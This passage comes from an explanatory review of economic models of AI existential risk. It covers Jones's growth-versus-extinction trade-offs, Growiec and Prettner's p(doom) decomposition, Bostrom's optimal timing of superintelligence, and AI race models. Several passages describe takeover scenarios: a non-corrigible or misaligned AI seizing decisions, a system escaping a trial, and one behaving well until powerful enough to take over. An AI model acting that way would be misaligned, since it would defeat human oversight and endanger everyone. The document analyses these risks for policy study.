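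- With γ = 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c. This reaches 10 when ln c = 4, so consumption rises by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the risk over the whole period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
- With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1. This reaches 10 when c = 11/7, a rise of 57%. That takes 4.5 years, and the risk is about 4%.
- With γ = 3, v(c) = 6.5c² − 0.5. Consumption rises by 27% in 2.4 years, and the risk is about 2%.

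If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g/δ falls to 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth. People should then shut the AI down immediately, under all three values of γ. With γ = 1, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of human extinction to not using the AI at all.

Jones emphasised this sensitivity, and a small update to the inputs illustrates it. His later work puts American consumption at $56,000 per person, which makes a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. Because that is below 5, people facing a 2% yearly risk should now, under the model, use the AI for about five years if γ is 1 and for about one year if γ is 2. The model is more useful for identifying which inputs matter than for deciding when to stop.

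### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In a richer version of the model, people choose once whether to adopt the AI, and all the extinction risk comes at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100. With AI, consumption either grows at 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite. Mortality either stays the same or halves, which raises life expectancy to 200. The break-even risk is 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI).

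| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, same mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, someone in the model would refuse infinite wealth because of an 8% risk, since wealth can add only so much to utility. A year's utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 at today's consumption and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Someone who would otherwise stay at today's standard of living for good should therefore risk at most one chance in seven, or 14%, to reach the ceiling immediately. The figure in the table is about half that because ordinary growth of 2% a year would take people towards the same ceiling anyway.

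If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that many economists use values above 1.

The ceiling doesn't apply to longer life. In the model, a person's second century is as good as the first, apart from a discount of 1% a year. At today's mortality rate of 1% a year, a person can expect 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 discounted years of life. Halving mortality raises that to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. A person would therefore break even by accepting a 25% risk of immediate death in exchange for halved mortality, even if the AI adds nothing to consumption. That 25% accounts for most of the 26.5–30.4% in the table. As Jones puts it, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", so a person can offset one against the other directly.

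Bostrom's comparison with surgery relies on the same trade, and its answer also depends on what would happen without AI. Jones assumes that, without AI, mortality would stay at 1% permanently. If ordinary medicine would lower it to 0.75%, the risk of catastrophe that longer life alone could justify falls from 25% to about 14%. A doubling of life expectancy is also at the optimistic end of the forecasts, and far beyond anything AI has achieved in a clinical trial.

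With γ = 2, the choice may depend almost entirely on this medical question. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That is almost exactly the break-even risk if AI brings only 10% growth, and far below it if AI also doubles lifespans. But that estimate also covers futures without such powerful AI, so the risk to compare with the table is probably higher.

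### A planner who almost always declines

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached a much more cautious verdict. They set a higher bar for transformative AI, requiring it to do every economically valuable task better than people. They then break the risk into four probabilities:

- p₁: such AI arrives
- p₂: it takes over the important decisions
- p₃: its goals are misaligned, meaning they conflict with human flourishing
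- p₄: its goals start out well aligned, but it is not corrigible, meaning nobody can correct them when they later prove mistaken

The probability of catastrophe is then p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. If each of these four probabilities is one half, the total is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner also show how different beliefs can produce similar totals, though they stress that the component figures are their own illustrations.

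They describe five ways a takeover could end badly. The AI might care nothing for people and use the world's resources for something else. It might pursue a version of human welfare that leaves out something vital, such as oxygen or fresh water. It might pursue a version that includes something deadly, such as an irresistible new drug. It might pursue the right goals but fail to correct the mounting side effects of growth. Or people might come to depend on it completely before it stops working.

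Their central calculation uses γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3% a year, and growth of 30% with AI against 1.75% without it. A benevolent planner who decides for everyone would then choose AI only in these cases:

- if there is a single risk of immediate extinction, only if it is below 0.28% (one passage misprints this as 0.0028%);
- if extinction is certain to come eventually, only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover;
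- if there is a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction and a further risk of extinction after 50 years because the AI is not corrigible, only if that further risk is below 1.2%;
- if the yearly risk keeps rising as people get richer, never.

The 0.28% and 196-year figures express the same tolerance for risk. At a 3% discount rate, everything after year 196 has about 0.28% of the weight of the whole future, so losing it for certain is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now.

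The acceptable risk again depends heavily on risk aversion (γ). The planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction if γ were 1, but a risk of only about 1 in 87,000 if γ were 2. Growiec and Prettner consider values above 1 realistic because most estimates from individual behaviour fall in that range. They conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid such AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

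That conclusion is far stricter than Jones's, although Growiec and Prettner use a γ below 2 and assume three times as much growth. The difference comes mainly from how they value life. They measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum and set utility to zero at that minimum. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. That number looks like a figure in dollars per person, which would put subsistence at about one dollar a year. With γ = 1.5, this ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of 6, which is based on what policymakers use.

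Using Jones's value of life in their formula, while keeping their growth rates, discounting and γ, raises the break-even risk from 0.28% to about 16%. With γ = 2, it is about 8%. They vary growth, discounting and risk aversion in their tables but not the subsistence level, so the tables don't show this effect. Higher risk aversion still justifies more caution, but "almost completely safe" follows only if people value their lives at about 70 times the figure used in policy.

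Their model also assumes that rapid growth requires giving up control. They argue that human decision-makers would be too slow for a fully automated economy, and they compare a takeover with a world that grows at 1.75%. If people could keep control and still have, for example, 6% growth, a takeover would add much less, and the planner should accept even less risk for that gain.

### How much to spend on safety

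Developers may build the technology regardless of what a planner would choose. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) therefore took development as given and asked how much would be worth paying to make it safer. He began with the covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. At the $10 million value of life, a person should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5% of GDP a year, without giving any weight to future generations. This is an upper limit because it assumes the spending removes the whole risk.

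To allow for less effective spending, Jones built a model with three main ingredients:

spending ÷ remaining consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. In the baseline, the risk of extinction after ten years is 1%. Spending can at most halve this risk, and spending one year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

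Jones then varied the uncertain inputs in 10 million simulations. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, and zero in about a third, where the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. Allowing for risks of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7%.

These percentages look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model seems to compare the benefit with only one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts ten. If it counted all ten years, spending 15.8% would be the best policy for a 10% risk, and the baseline planner would spend nothing if the risk were 1%.

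That would be a poor reason to spend nothing on safety, because the baseline rests on a very pessimistic assumption, that spending a year's entire GDP removes only a quarter of the risk. The first few billion dollars could well achieve far more per dollar. A simpler approach is to calculate how much a given sum would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Valuing the lives of about 340 million Americans at $10 million each gives a total of $3,400 trillion, so $100 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of them all dying by 1 in 34,000. In slides from February 2026 titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) called spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, easy to justify. A month earlier, Gilson (2026) reported that Jones had suggested spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. The case for either amount depends on whether the field could spend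 it well, and Jones lists the evidence on effectiveness as an open question.

Growiec and Prettner give still higher figures. Even with γ = 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Consumption in their scenario grows by 30% a year, so the remaining eighth would exceed today's consumption within about seven years, which makes the sacrifice less absurd than it sounds. Unlike their break-even risks at higher γ, this result hardly depends on the subsistence level. With Jones's value of life, the share is still about 80%. But these figures assume that the sacrifice would remove the risk with certainty, and nobody is offering that guarantee.

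### What the models assume

Jones called the yearly risks of 1% and 2% in his simple model "completely made up". The break-even calculations replace them with a threshold that readers can compare with their own risk estimates, but still require a growth forecast. If AI raises growth from 2% to 4% rather than to 10%, the break-even risk with γ = 2 and unchanged mortality falls from 4.9% to 2.5%.

Later work by Jones makes the slower path more plausible. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) expected AI to change things profoundly over 25 years, though not necessarily over five. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* attributes the delay to "weak links", the tasks still done by humans, because growth speeds up only after AI has taken over most of them. Harm can come earlier, because damage to one link may be enough. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman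 only at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. People would then bear some of the risk years before they received most of the benefits, whereas in *The A.I. Dilemma* both arrive together.

The models also treat catastrophe as death, with a utility of zero. That suits extinction but may not suit permanent disempowerment, which many forecasts of catastrophe include. If a disempowered future kept half the value of the good outcome, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to about 10%. If it were as much worse than death as the good outcome is better than death, the acceptable risk would fall to about 2.4%. Jones's model also treats the certain death of 10% of people as equally bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's own risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people would judge the chance of extinction to be worse, which would lower the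 acceptable risk.

In the model, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the break-even risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If it does not, then with γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when the planner discounts the future much less, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears. If AI halves mortality, the same reduction in discounting raises the break-even risk from about 30% to 91%.

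This reversal depends on how the population changes when people live longer. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. In another of his examples, the number of births each year is fixed, so doubling the length of life doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%. But if the population were capped, longer lives would leave room for fewer births, and the total number of years lived would stay the same. A planner who counted everyone equally would then accept no risk of extinction merely to make lives longer, though people alive today would still gain from living longer.

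People with the same γ can also disagree about how much risk to accept, because they consume different amounts. If γ is 2, a person values a year of life at 7c − 1 years of their own consumption, where c is their consumption as a multiple of the average. Someone with half the average consumption values it at only 2.5 years, and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone with twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. But poor people have reason to take the larger risk only if the growth reaches them, which the models simply assume.

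Economists infer γ from choices such as how people save and work, within the range of incomes people actually have. Nobody has chosen between ordinary life and a 55-fold rise in consumption, either for themselves or for the species. Growiec and Prettner warn that willingness to shift consumption over time may be a poor guide to willingness to risk extinction, although their formula uses one number for both.

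Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and company heads, whose careers suggest an unusual tolerance for risk, will make the decision instead of a benevolent planner. Jones wondered in his 2025 slides whether entrepreneurs may simply not be very risk averse. Even if they agreed on every forecast, a founder with a γ close to 1 would accept a 35% risk for 10% growth, while a citizen with a γ of 2 would accept 4.9%. The founder's company also has no financial reason to count most of the harm to everyone else, so Jones has raised the idea of taxing the specialised chips that AI runs on to subsidise safety.

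## How long a delay is added safety worth, and to whom?

If research makes transformative AI safer each year, a planner who thinks it too dangerous today might do better to wait than to build it now or never build it, although people will go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom modelled this choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counting only the interests of people already alive. Under many of his assumptions, the best delay is a few years or none, even when the launch could well kill everyone. In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The two results are compatible because the earlier paper also counts people who could live in the future.

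### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

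(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The general version uses four numbers: the yearly death rate before the launch (m₀) and after a successful one (m₁), and the quality of a year of life before (q₀) and after (q₁). At a constant death rate m, a person can expect 1/m more years, so a successful launch is worth q₁/m₁ and the status quo q₀/m₀. Therefore:

break-even risk = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

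If life after the launch is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives and doesn't improve their quality of life, the break-even risk falls to 33%.

The 97% also depends on valuing a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as one today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom uses in later models, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The break-even risk is then 44%. If only half of the survivors received the longer lives, it would be 28%.

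### When to stop waiting

In the next model, the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while 2.5% of people (1 in 40) die each year from ordinary causes. Another year's wait costs existing people about 2.5% of what the launch is worth to them, because that is the share who will miss it. In return they get a safer launch and one more ordinary year of life. These gains shrink as the risk falls, and they no longer justify waiting once the risk reaches

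p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The best delay is ln(p₀/p*)/r, the time the risk takes to fall from its starting level, p₀, to p*. Here r is the continuous rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by a share g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year. Then r is 0.105 and p* is 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%. The risk falls to that level after 9.4 years. People alive today can expect 700 more years of life on average if the launch is immediate, and about 910 if it happens after 9.4 years.

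The delays below come from Bostrom's table, and the launch risks follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait until the risk is | Best delay if it starts at 20% | Best delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
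| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, another year of waiting adds almost no safety, and 2.5% of the people alive die in the meantime. When it is very fast, a year or two of waiting removes most of the danger. Progress between these extremes favours a long delay. But people living through the two kinds of early launch face very different risks. If the risk starts at 80%, it is still 80% at launch when progress is very slow, and about 1% when progress is very fast.

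(The same table gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year. This looks like a copying error, since the formula gives about 31 years.)

### Discounting, better lives and enough life

Bostrom then adds three considerations, one at a time. Each column of delays below keeps the assumptions of the previous column, and the last column gives the risk at launch with all three considerations included.

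| Starting risk, yearly fall | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Extra years also worth less | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 50%, 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50%, 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
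| 80%, 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years | 58.1% |

Discounting the future favours a longer wait before launch because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, but barely reduces the loss from an early death. This effect is largest when safety improves slowly. The prospect of a better life after launch favours a shorter wait, because people spend each year of delay in worse conditions. If that life is good enough, discounting instead favours an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

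The prospect of a better life can justify only so much impatience, because a better life also means more to lose if AI goes wrong. Even for an infinitely good life, it is best to wait whenever the risk exceeds (m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r), where ρ is the discount rate. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, that limit is about 34%.

Third, people may value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom represents this with a risk aversion (γ) of 0.26, taken from research on how people value length of life. This γ measures something different from the γ in Jones's model, which concerned consumption. At 0.26, twice as many years are worth about 1.67 times as much, so a person would reject a coin flip between dying now and doubling their remaining life, but would accept the gamble if the chance of dying were 40%. I doubt many people would accept it at those odds, and a higher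 γ would lengthen the delays.

### Fast before AGI, slow after it

In the models so far, superintelligence is ready to launch and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom next divides the time before launch into two phases. The first lasts until developers have AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people). The second is a deliberate pause between having it and releasing it widely. He expects safety to improve fastest early in the pause, because researchers will be able to examine the actual system and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems.

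In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five years and 2% after that. If launching AGI today would carry a 50% risk, the risk is about 30% when AGI arrives, 21% four months later and 15% a year after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years, ending when the yearly rate drops from 25% to 10%. The best pause is under four months if the starting risk is 20%, and 4.9 years if it is 99%.

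Bostrom also lets the planner hurry through the first phase. With a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, hence his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This plan launches four years sooner than taking the full five years to reach AGI and then making the best short pause, but it raises the extinction risk at launch from about 8% to about 10%. Someone who cared only about avoiding extinction would therefore support the pause but oppose hurrying to AGI.

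The rates of progress are assumptions chosen to show the pattern, and nobody has measured how much safer a pause at that point would make a superintelligence. The model also assumes that all the danger from AGI itself comes at launch. But the systems that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, so a developer may not be able to study a dangerous system safely for a year before releasing it. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous once AGI exists. If the ordinary death rate doubles during the pause, the best pause in the scenario above, with a starting risk of 80%, falls from 3.0 years to 1.3. However, danger from the unreleased system itself would also be a reason to reach AGI later.

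A fixed date is rarely the best plan if people can learn how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and developers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. In the five-year scenario, testing raises the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a scenario where AGI is available immediately, testing brings the average launch forward by two years and makes it slightly riskier, because the planner no longer holds back systems that keep passing. These gains depend on decision-makers stopping when a system fails a test.

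Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Development could move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. A temporary pause could become permanent. He gives no probabilities for any of these, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully rather than an estimate of its cost. (Whether one company could bring about such a delay at all depends on its rivals.)

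### The old, the ill and the young

How long a person should want to wait depends on how many years they have left, which varies widely around the average of 40. If the risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the simple formula implies that someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. The formula assumes that a person's yearly chance of dying is constant, but it rises with age, so the formula overstates how likely both people are to die in the next few years. Both should therefore want to wait longer than these figures suggest, but they would still disagree about how long.

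Bostrom points out that people who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Many theories of justice, which philosophers call prioritarian, give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, so on these theories the best launch date is even earlier. Like Jones's models, this argument assumes that the benefits would reach the worst off.

One could resist this conclusion by arguing that people who reach 70 or so have had a full life and gain little from further years. Old people would then gain less from a launch, the risk to the young would matter more, and the best delay would be much longer. Bostrom thinks this idea confuses age with the poor health that now comes with it. He cites a study in which most hospital patients aged 80 and over valued their remaining time highly. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange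 for excellent health.

People also care about their families. A grandmother may want a longer delay for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want a shorter one for hers. Bostrom guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out.

### If future generations count

*Astronomical Waste* takes the impersonal view, on which the loss of people who would otherwise have existed also counts. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future would last one billion, delaying its start by ten million years would lose 1% of it, the same expected loss as a 1% chance of losing it all. Each percentage point of risk avoided is therefore worth ten million years of delay, or more if the future would last longer.

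We can compare the two papers directly by changing one number in the timing formula. In the person-affecting version, that number is the share of living people who die during each year of waiting, 2.5%. For someone who cares only whether humanity survives, those deaths don't affect the outcome as long as other people replace the dead. The number becomes the yearly chance that war, disease or something else destroys humanity before superintelligence arrives to help prevent it. If that chance is 0.1% a year, and a successful launch would remove it, then under the formula it is best to wait until the risk from launching has fallen to 0.001/(0.001 + r).

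| Risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year | Best delay | Risk at launch | Share of people alive today who die before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting years of life for existing people | 9.4 years | 19% | 21% |
| Counting only humanity's survival | about 38 years | 0.9% | 61% |

Both rows use the same forecasts of AI risk and safety progress, so the long wait comes entirely from replacing the death rate of individuals with humanity's much lower risk of extinction from other causes. The wait is 38 years rather than millions because, once the risk from AI is below 1%, waiting longer adds more risk from other causes than it removes from AI. A delay of ten million years would be worthwhile only if nothing else was likely to destroy humanity first.

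Few people hold either view in its pure form. In the same example, if existing people would give up 10% of their expected remaining life for the sake of everyone who might come later, the best delay would rise from 9.4 years to about 20, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. In reply to comments on the paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it could be part of a more plausible view. If it is only a part, his short delays are closer to a lower limit than to a recommendation.

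### Objections to the bargain

Olle Häggström observes that Bostrom tolerates risk because the gains are so large, not because he thinks extinction is unlikely. This explains why so much of the criticism concerns whose gains he counts. One reader of Bostrom's online version objected that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. A defender can reply that no earlier generation had a realistic chance of living for centuries, so a slim hope would not have justified much risk. But the objection still shows that the person-affecting view permits each generation in turn to risk the species for the sake of its own members' survival, which would make the species unlikely to last.

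A second objection starts from a footnote where Bostrom says the probability of doom could also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. Read that way, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years of life each would just break even. Most people would call that mass murder for the benefit of a few. A defender of the original gamble can reply that it gives everyone the same chance, which many people think is fairer than choosing the victims in advance. But the gamble may leave nobody to rebuild, so anyone who cares at all about future generations has a reason to think it worse than a massacre that leaves survivors.

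The 97% figure comes from the simplest model, and Bostrom warns that none of his models supports a particular policy on its own. But under the later models, a risk of extinction can still be acceptable, though the figures are lower. A 19% risk of extinction means about 1.5 billion expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. The surgery comparison makes such a risk sound more acceptable than it is, because a patient normally consents to an operation, and many of the people at risk here would refuse.

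In the simple model, a planner who counts only the people alive at the time would not put off the launch again every year. The best delay is about nine years now, but after a year the risk has fallen from 50% to 45% and the best remaining delay is about eight years. I don't find the model's results reassuring, though, if the expected progress fails to arrive. If the risk is still 50%, a planner who continues to expect it to fall by 10% a year will choose another 9.4 years, and could do so indefinitely. If she instead concludes that the true rate is only 1%, she should launch immediately under the model, at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

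Bostrom describes two ways in which a delay might never end. People may keep putting off an immediate danger, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps hesitating. Or the people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, with decades to spare, because others in the same position keep replacing them. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body that controls the date.

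Bostrom also does not estimate how likely ordinary medicine is to extend life, but he does calculate, as special cases, how it would change the best pause. In a scenario where AGI is available now and the risk starts at 80%, a fall in the ordinary death rate to one in 1,400 lengthens the best pause from 6.3 to 18 years, or to about 34 years at a discount rate of 1.5%. He suggests that a 50-year wait might make sense if people became confident of a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years. Anyone optimistic about medicine without superintelligence should therefore want a longer delay than his main tables show.

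Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disputes the case for delay. *Astronomical Waste* treats the loss of humanity as the loss of nearly all future value. Barnett argues that this fits an asteroid better than an AI takeover, since AI systems that replaced us could build a civilisation of their own. If their lives had value, the loss from an impartial point of view would be much smaller than the whole future, while a delay would certainly lead to the deaths of many people now alive.

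Barnett's argument removes the impersonal case for delay only on the strong assumption that we have no reason to expect a future run by AI to be worse than one run by people. If the AI future would be worth 90% as much, each percentage point of risk avoided would still be worth a million years of delay instead of ten million. Even at 99.9%, it would be worth 10,000 years. Barnett doubts that we have a reason to expect the AI future to be worse, because human societies have not been especially devoted to maximising welfare either. But we don't know whether the AI systems would be conscious, and if they weren't, their civilisation might have no value. His argument also doesn't address the loss to existing people whom a takeover might kill.

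### Getting richer and learning while waiting

Economists have studied similar questions. In his original model, Jones considers how long to use a dangerous AI but gives people no chance to make it safer first. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include safety progress during a pause and economic growth without AI. Houlden later corrected the code behind his results, so figures taken from the first version may be wrong.

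Under Jones's simple stopping rule, with 10% growth, a 2% yearly risk and a γ of 2, people should not use the AI at all. Suppose they pause for ten years, during which the yearly risk halves and ordinary growth of 2% a year makes them 22% richer. The AI is then worth using for about two and a half years, at a total risk of about 2.5%. If they had not become richer, it would be worth using for 4.5 years, at a total risk of about 4%. A pause therefore makes the AI more acceptable by making it safer, but it also makes people richer and so more cautious.

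*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove very harmful. In the model, firms in many sectors can adopt the technology, and some that do will be unable to switch back if a disaster occurs. Society becomes more confident that the technology is safe as years pass without a disaster. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

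Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being harmless and bringing benefits worth 100, and a 20% chance of doing irreversible damage worth 300. Adopting it everywhere at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Suppose also that a year's trial in a tenth of the economy would reveal whether it is harmless, and that the delay would reduce the benefits from 100 to 95. With the trial, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 95 − 0.2 × 30 = 70, because any damage would be confined to a tenth of the economy.

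They also find that, contrary to the usual argument for speed, faster growth makes slower adoption optimal if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. In that case, a more productive technology brings larger disasters as well as larger benefits, so learning about the danger while the technology is still limited becomes more valuable.

This argument is strongest for harms that a limited trial can reveal, such as fraud, cyberattacks or failures in hospitals. It is weaker for a superintelligence that could escape from the trial and kill everyone, because the first clear evidence of danger might come too late to act on. A year without disaster would also prove little if a dangerous system behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that firms adopt the technology too quickly when they do not bear all of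 the damage it could do, so a society could not leave the pace to companies even if it knew what the right pace was.

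## How does competition between developers change the total risk?

Even a developer that would lose everything in a catastrophe may take fewer safety precautions if a rival could otherwise finish first. In most models of such races, rivalry makes AI more dangerous than it would be with a single developer. Results differ on whether each additional competitor adds to the danger, and on whether competitors behave more safely when they know how far ahead the others are.

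### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

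Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader takes every precaution, its score is 0.4, and the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.6. Winning is then worth almost 0.6 to the follower, while losing to a completely safe rival is worth only 0.5. The follower therefore cuts its safety, and the leader has to cut its own in response. They stop when the leader's safety falls to 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. To win, the follower would now have to cut its safety to 0.4, which would make winning worth 0.4, the same as letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.8).

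In general, if the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by Δ,

winner's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

If the lead stays at 0.4 but enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk of disaster rises to 60%. The risk also rises to 60% if enmity stays at 0.5 but the lead shrinks to 0.2. In both cases disaster is more likely than not, even though both teams would prefer a safe victory by the leader.

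### More teams, more enmity, more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than skimping on precautions. They then solved the model for n teams under three assumptions about what the teams know, with safety again capped at 1:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = µ/(e × n).
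- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(e × (n − 1) + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the winner's safety is Δ/e, as above.

The figures in the table come from their formulas. Each cell gives the average risk of disaster with two teams, then with five.

| µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
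| 1 | 1 | 50% → 80% | 67% → 83% | 67% → 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% → 60% | 56% → 72% | 42% → 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% → 0% | 5% → 17% | 19% → 39% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0% → 0% | 3.0% → 1.3% | 10% → 22% |

More enmity or a lower µ either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. Adding a team usually raises it too, but in the bottom row the risk falls from 3.0% to 1.3% when each team knows only its own capability. This happens because, although each team takes fewer precautions as its rivals multiply, having more teams makes the winner more likely to be a very capable one, which can take more precautions and still win. Armstrong and colleagues noted this reversal, but with these settings the risk is lowest at four teams, then climbs to 2.6% with seven and 10% with nine.

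Armstrong and colleagues also warned that information is dangerous. In the table, complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, but once teams know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals can raise or lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, a reckless winner is likely only when all the teams are weak. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the winner is reckless whenever the runner-up is close behind. Developers who publish test scores with every release are nearer to the second case.

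Developers could lower their enmity by agreeing to a "windfall clause", a promise made in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, one leads by 0.4, and both pledge half the prize to causes that they value 80% as highly as keeping the money. The winner's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72, so the risk falls from 60% to 28%. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.4 to 0.65, because the better chance of avoiding disaster more than makes up for the smaller prize. The promise is hard to make credible, since a company that wins such a race may become powerful enough to break it.

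### Luck, laggards and cheaper safety

The team with the highest score always wins in the 2013 model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states:

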